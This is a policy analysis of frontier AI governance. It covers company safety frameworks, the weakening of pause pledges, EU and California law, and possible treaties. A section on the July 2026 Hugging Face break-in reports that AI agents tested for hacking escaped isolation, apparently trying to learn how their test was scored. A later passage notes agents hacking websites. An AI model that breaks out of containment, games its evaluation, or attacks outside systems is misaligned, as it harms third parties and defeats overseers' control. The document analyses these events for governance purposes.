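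Stelling and colleagues scored the quality of the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

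The criteria for these scores are much more demanding than the Seoul commitments, so a company could keep every promise it made at Seoul and still score poorly. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

Some of the detailed findings bear on what the companies promised. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, although the Seoul promise to stop is unconditional. The frameworks were also weak on loss of control, one of the two dangers the ministers identified at Seoul. For this risk, companies typically described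 research they might do instead of safeguards they would use.

The case of xAI shows how little a company's own thresholds can achieve. Its draft framework set specific thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose abilities in cybersecurity tests exceeded them, without the evaluation report that the framework had led people to expect. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained the thresholds. Although the draft was not a firm promise, removing the thresholds after a model had exceeded them defeated their purpose.

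Companies seem to have done better on the earlier promises to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen signatories, and the top six each reached at least 66%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. These scores cannot be compared directly with those for the safety frameworks because the criteria differ. The companies that signed first generally scored higher than those that joined later, and the study suggests that their existing business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did.

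### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had the highest-scoring framework and later made the most conspicuous retreat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

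The argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. This worry is reasonable, but companies were already competing in May 2024, when Anthropic and the other signatories promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, with no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the signatories kept the right to change their approach if they explained why, and it did publish an explanation. But if that right includes dropping the promise to stop, a company can withdraw the promise whenever it finds a reason to.

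The explanation was also incomplete. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared version 3.0 with the previous version and found 86 substantive changes. Fifty-six weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, four strengthened one, and 26 added something new. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promises to act alone, but did not mention 27 of the 86 changes, even in general terms. One of these 27 removed a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

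Zhu also examined revisions by six other companies. Across all seven, 75% of the substantive changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies also added 173 commitments. If these additions are counted as changes, the share falls to just under half.

An unusual weakness of the study is that Zhu, the only human coder, coded the changes with help from Claude models, which are made by one of the companies under study. When Zhu had two other Claude models code a sample, the share of weakening changes fell by several percentage points but remained large. A check by other human coders would be more convincing.

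Other leading companies have retreated from similar pledges. In 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns, so their grades may be harsh (the highest was Anthropic's C+). Their finding about pauses is easier to trust because it fits the changes Zhu found in the documents.

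A company that makes a weaker promise may still withhold some of its models. TAG24 notes that Anthropic withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from the public to stop hackers from exploiting it, but Anthropic was free to decide otherwise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, points out that these voluntary commitments do not require companies to justify their safety decisions before any outside forum. It adds that when one company lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to do the same. Some frameworks allow for this. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have released.

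### Where similar promises have become law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and its postponement of the rules for high-risk systems did not affect them. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. According to Zhu, signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year and send the Office any update within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed.

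California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB-53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, a case the Convention leaves unclear. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

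New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The California law makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company still writes much of that framework itself. The law requires companies to justify changes, but this would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge to pause, since a company can comply by publishing the change and its reasons. Zhu found no sign that companies identified their changes more fully after the law took effect, but compared only three revisions from before that date with five from after it.

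Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in different documents. Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and its clause on revisions closely follows the California law. Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's voluntary policy at the time to be more comprehensive than this framework. If courts decide that the law covers only the compliance document, a company could break its more ambitious voluntary promises without being fined.

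### The promises on the three scales

The table rates the main promises and laws on obligation, precision and delegation. Abbott and colleagues designed these scales for agreements between states, so for the two laws "delegation" means the power of a regulator or court to apply them. The companies' Seoul commitments are more precise than anything governments promised each other at the summits, but no more binding.

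| Text | Who promised what to whom | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU told each other they would study the risks and develop policies | Not binding | Low | None |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 governments set out guidance that companies can choose to follow | Not binding | Low to moderate | Low: the OECD collects companies' reports |
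| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU told each other they would work towards risk thresholds | Not binding | Low, though it identifies two severe risks | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 20 companies promised governments and the public to set thresholds and, in the extreme, to stop | Not binding | Moderate: companies choose the thresholds | None |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | The two governments told each other they would communicate about AI incidents | No published duty to report | Low: no published list of incidents | None |
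| White House accord (2026) | Six companies promised the US government controls and outside audit | Not binding | Low to moderate | Low: an external auditor |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies owe duties under EU law | Binding | Moderate: the code of practice adds detail | High: the AI Office and courts |
| California's SB-53 | Large developers owe duties under state law | Binding | Mixed: exact deadlines, but companies write their own frameworks | Fairly high: fines for violations |

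## Could promises on frontier risk become a treaty in the same way?

A treaty on frontier AI would need much of what made the Convention possible. The Convention's negotiators had an agreed definition, existing legal duties to build on, an organisation willing to host them, mostly friendly governments, obligations that were easy to meet and room for exemptions. For frontier risk, some of these conditions are partly met, but there is hardly any room for exemptions.

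### Which conditions still hold

Negotiators could start from the OECD's definition of an AI system, but they would also have to define which models count as frontier models. Most proposals use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can count operations before a model is finished, but the count does not measure how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. There is no agreed measure of the danger itself, least of all for loss of control.

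For weapons risks, negotiators could build on existing law. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons already oblige nearly every state to prevent people on its territory from making them, and a new treaty could spell out what that means for AI developers. But the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has no power over those developers. It published a report on AI in March 2026 and wants companies to work with it. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for outside review.

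No treaty deals with loss of control over AI. Caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, has said that EU law requires companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to assess and reduce this risk, but that nothing similar applies worldwide.

Several organisations would be willing to host talks. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on governments to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk. He wants the framework by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. But he leaves office at the end of December, so the work would fall to his successor. China proposed a dedicated AI institution in July 2025, the first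 major power to do so, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. The agreement to create a world organisation followed in Shanghai a year later.

The difficulty is finding a host that Washington and Beijing would both accept. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, without China. When reporters asked about it, China's foreign ministry said it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

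A treaty on frontier risk would need China, unlike the Convention. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Guterres warned in Barbados that two countries and a few companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. Rivals can still make treaties without shared values if they fear the same danger and can check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several on nuclear weapons because both feared a nuclear war and each could count the other's missiles from space.

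Complying with the Convention was easy for the EU and the United States because they had bargained for a text that fitted their own laws. A frontier treaty would also be easy for the EU, which has very few laboratories building the most advanced models, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Most of the burden would fall on American and Chinese companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers pause for 60 to 90 days after training a new model to check its safety, the Russian news site Nakanune.ru reports. That is a long time for a company whose rivals are a few months behind. A treaty would reduce this disadvantage because the rivals would have to wait too, which is probably the best economic argument for one.

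### Why exemptions are the hardest condition

Governments reached agreement on the Convention partly by giving themselves more freedom in how they deal with companies and by leaving out national security, defence and most pre-release research. Frontier risk arises in these same areas. Private companies build the models, armies and intelligence agencies want the models' hacking abilities, and a dangerous ability may first appear in a test months before the model's public release.

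With these exemptions, a rights treaty still covers welfare offices, courts, schools and police forces, but a frontier treaty would have almost nothing left to regulate. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of one proposal, therefore recommends covering private and public developers, and military as well as civilian models.

Negotiators could start with civilian AI, since governments are more willing to let inspectors into a company than into an army. But the same model can have both civilian and military uses, so a developer that sold to a defence ministry might claim a military exemption for most of its work.

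### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposedly isolated while OpenAI tested their hacking abilities. According to METR's investigation that August, they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

If the Convention had been in force and the United States had ratified it, its duties would have fallen on the American government, not on OpenAI.

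Because OpenAI is a private company, the government could have chosen "other appropriate measures" over the Convention's detailed duties, unless OpenAI was running the test for a public authority. The government might have cited California's law or the companies' voluntary commitments as such measures. If a government agency had ordered the test, the detailed duties would have applied in full, unless the agency was protecting national security.

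The research exemption would matter if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The Convention does not exempt testing done "in such a way" that it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI could argue that it had designed a closed test, which could not affect anyone outside until the isolation failed. On a stricter reading, the exemption would depend on what the agents could do if they got out. That reading seems better because the article refers to the potential for interference, and on OpenAI's reading the government would have no duty until the harm had begun.

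The risk must also be to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention would probably cover the test if the agents could have reached users' private files, because of the right to privacy. The link to anyone's rights is much weaker if the agents could only have damaged the company's servers or found the answers to a test.

If the Convention did apply, the US government would have needed measures to identify and prevent such risks, but it could have chosen most of the details. Even if the research exemption covered the test, it expressly preserves the Article 25 duty to exchange information on significant risks. The government might therefore have had to tell the other parties about the attack. It would not have had to meet a deadline, order OpenAI to stop or let outsiders investigate.

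Existing hacking law does not fill the gap. The Budapest Convention, to which the United States is a party, covers people who intentionally break into computers, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Turning the Seoul promise into a treaty clause

A treaty clause making the companies' Seoul promise on risk thresholds binding would have to settle four matters that the companies now mostly decide for themselves.

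| Question | The Seoul promise | A treaty clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Each company | The parties, probably in an annex they can update |
| Who measures? | The company, with outside help where it thinks fit | Evaluators with a legal right of access |
| What follows when a model crosses it? | The company stops, but it can rewrite its own rules | The home state must halt the work until evaluators accept the safeguards |
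| How do others verify this? | They read what the company publishes | Inspections, audits, or monitoring of chips and data centres |

The threshold should not go in the treaty's main text, where it would soon be out of date. An amendment to the Convention takes effect only if every party accepts it, and a frontier treaty with that rule could be stuck with a threshold meant for models several generations old. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a better method: a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a listed substance for all parties. But under that method governments would have to accept limits they had voted against, and they gave no such power to the Convention's Conference of the Parties.

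Frontier risk is hard to measure because a reassuring test result may only mean that the testers did not try hard. A treaty clause would have to specify how much time and access evaluators get, and whether they can test a model with its safeguards switched off. Hungary has proposed making independent evaluators compulsory in frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty that answers most of these questions. Strict oversight would begin only when a developer exceeded a set amount of compute, which is easy to count. Auditors would then examine the developer's model, information security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if experts judged the risks unacceptable.

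A conditional treaty should be easier to sign, because a government that doubts the danger can expect that the power to pause will never be used. But the duties become burdensome just when the technology is most valuable. A government whose leading company had been told to stop would have a strong reason to leave the treaty, so the notice period for withdrawal would matter a great deal.

Experts disagree most about verification. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. However, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from an Oxford research group, argues that some of the obstacles may have no technical solution.

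*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks for lessons in past agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological security and on export controls. It discusses, among other problems, the trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a laboratory is complying may also see secrets worth stealing. The problem is worse for AI than for missiles because a thief can copy a model's weights.

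### A protocol to the Convention

Governments could build on the Framework Convention. Once it is in force, its parties could recommend, for example, that the research exemption never cover hacking tests with AI agents. Such guidance would need no ratification but would not be binding. A protocol could require the states that ratify it to license frontier developers or make companies report serious incidents.

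The main argument for a protocol is convenience, since the Council of Europe has the staff and experience to prepare one. But the Convention's first parties are likely to be the EU and its neighbours, which have few frontier developers. China would have to accept a treaty on human rights and democracy before it could join a protocol. A protocol could set a useful example, but it would not apply where most of the risk arises.

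### A new treaty that includes China

Many people who want a frontier treaty see nuclear weapons controls as a model. Caleaeuropeana.ro reports that Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement "modelled on nuclear non-proliferation", with the EU taking a leading role. It adopted the resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times.

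The vote carries less weight than you might think from these numbers. The resolution is not binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*, and most of it concerns AI in elections, lawmaking and public administration. It also calls for safeguards from the development stage that do not unduly slow innovation or competitiveness, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*, but a pause at a threshold would slow both.

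The nuclear model would also be an odd choice for the EU. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. A close copy for AI would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while everyone else, including Europe, went without, so the Parliament presumably wants something looser.

*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defends the nuclear comparison. Governments let peaceful nuclear energy spread but slowed the spread of weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which few companies can make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* replies that AI has uses in every sector, and that anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. Controls on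 chips could limit who trains the largest models, but they do much less once a developer has published a model's weights.

Some proposals go much further. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban creating artificial superintelligence under present conditions, in the expectation that it would kill everyone. Even this draft says, in its preamble, that the treaty's stability relies on being able to verify that all parties comply.

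In September 2025, scientists and politicians launched a less sweeping proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of things that AI must never do. On 1 December 2026, EU ministers were still calling for the launch of a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects the whole idea of a treaty, starting from the fact that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are spending so much on it. The Oxford paper adds a historical objection, finding no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. States that gave up chemical weapons, for instance, still had plenty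 of other weapons. This is the most serious objection to a frontier treaty, because nothing obvious could replace advanced AI. The paper does not conclude that a treaty is impossible, but considers it too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, restrictions backed by verification or an international monopoly on development would be most feasible.

A treaty could also start small. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the first treaty to deal with nuclear weapons was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which only kept nuclear tests and waste out of Antarctica. The essay compares many proposed AI treaties to the Antarctic Treaty because they may be worthwhile but do not address the main danger.

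The United States and China have taken a step of about this size. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This appears to be a political understanding rather than a treaty.

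### Domestic law first

The EU wrote its AI Act while it negotiated the Convention, and the Act made the Convention easy to ratify. Other governments could do the same for frontier AI by regulating their own developers and then writing a treaty around what their laws have in common. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Paul Triolo similarly thinks that, for the US–China incident channel, each government must first make its own companies report incidents.

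This approach has already put binding duties on developers in the EU and California, and a protocol or new treaty is unlikely to do so as quickly. However, California cannot make treaties for the United States, and the federal government is hostile to regulation that might slow American companies. The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said in September that the United States would not let others regulate those companies so heavily that it could not outdo China, caleaeuropeana.ro reports.

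Governments without frontier developers have one way to pressure those companies, which is to restrict access to their markets. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell their products, dpa-AFX reports. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. The AI Act already works in much this way, since an American company must follow it to sell in Europe.

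Domestic laws would still not let Beijing check what American laboratories were doing, or let Washington check Chinese ones. A treaty between the two countries would need separate provisions for such checks, and these would be the hardest part to write.

### Five years against a few months

The Convention was adopted exactly five years after the ministers' first decision, and it was still not in force more than two years later.

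METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January 2026 METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. At four months per doubling, it would double fifteen times in the five years it took to write the Convention.

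Such a trend can't be relied on to last five years, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above sixteen hours. But even if progress were much slower, a threshold set at the start of the talks would be out of date by the end. Developers can change global security faster than states can design rules for them, according to Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*.

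Governments that wait for better knowledge risk acting too late. Hoxtell describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments do not know enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, the technology has become much harder to change.

A treaty need not take five years, though. CAHAI's study took more than two of those years, and the talks then waited for the European Commission's mandate. Most of the real bargaining happened in about a year. Governments have also moved faster when they were frightened. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was in force by October. They had been discussing a ban since 1958, so the crisis sped up work that was already well advanced.

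Frontier AI has had no such preparation. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, warns that talks begun in good faith after an AI crisis would still face serious hurdles, including how closely states would let others monitor them. Governments that want to be able to agree on a treaty after a crisis would have to work on verification beforehand.

### Have incidents changed the incentives?

People who want a treaty argue that governments and companies now have reasons to act that they lacked in 2024. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that OpenAI's agents have hacked several websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories have reported similar incidents. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, though the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The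 Brussels Times. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the industry's own warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it uses a new model, and it has postponed its next training run by six weeks, according to Nakanune.ru. These delays cost money, so they are better evidence of concern than an essay. But Anthropic can end them whenever it likes, and in February 2026 it dropped its earlier pledge to pause. The companies' behaviour therefore strengthens the case for binding rules, but it is weaker evidence that such rules are coming.

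The American government has moved much less. According to Daily Sabah, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi risks little by saying this while Washington refuses to negotiate limits. Even if a later president wanted a treaty, the US Constitution would require two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

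Trump does not oppose every agreement. At the same meeting he accepted human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent said would not affect the two countries' competition in AI. In September he had also agreed to the channel for warning each other of AI incidents, although it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA. Both agreements require little of either country's developers. A binding duty to report serious incidents would also be a fairly light burden, and both governments might accept it. A duty to stop training at a threshold would be a heavy burden for both countries, and there is little sign that either would accept it.
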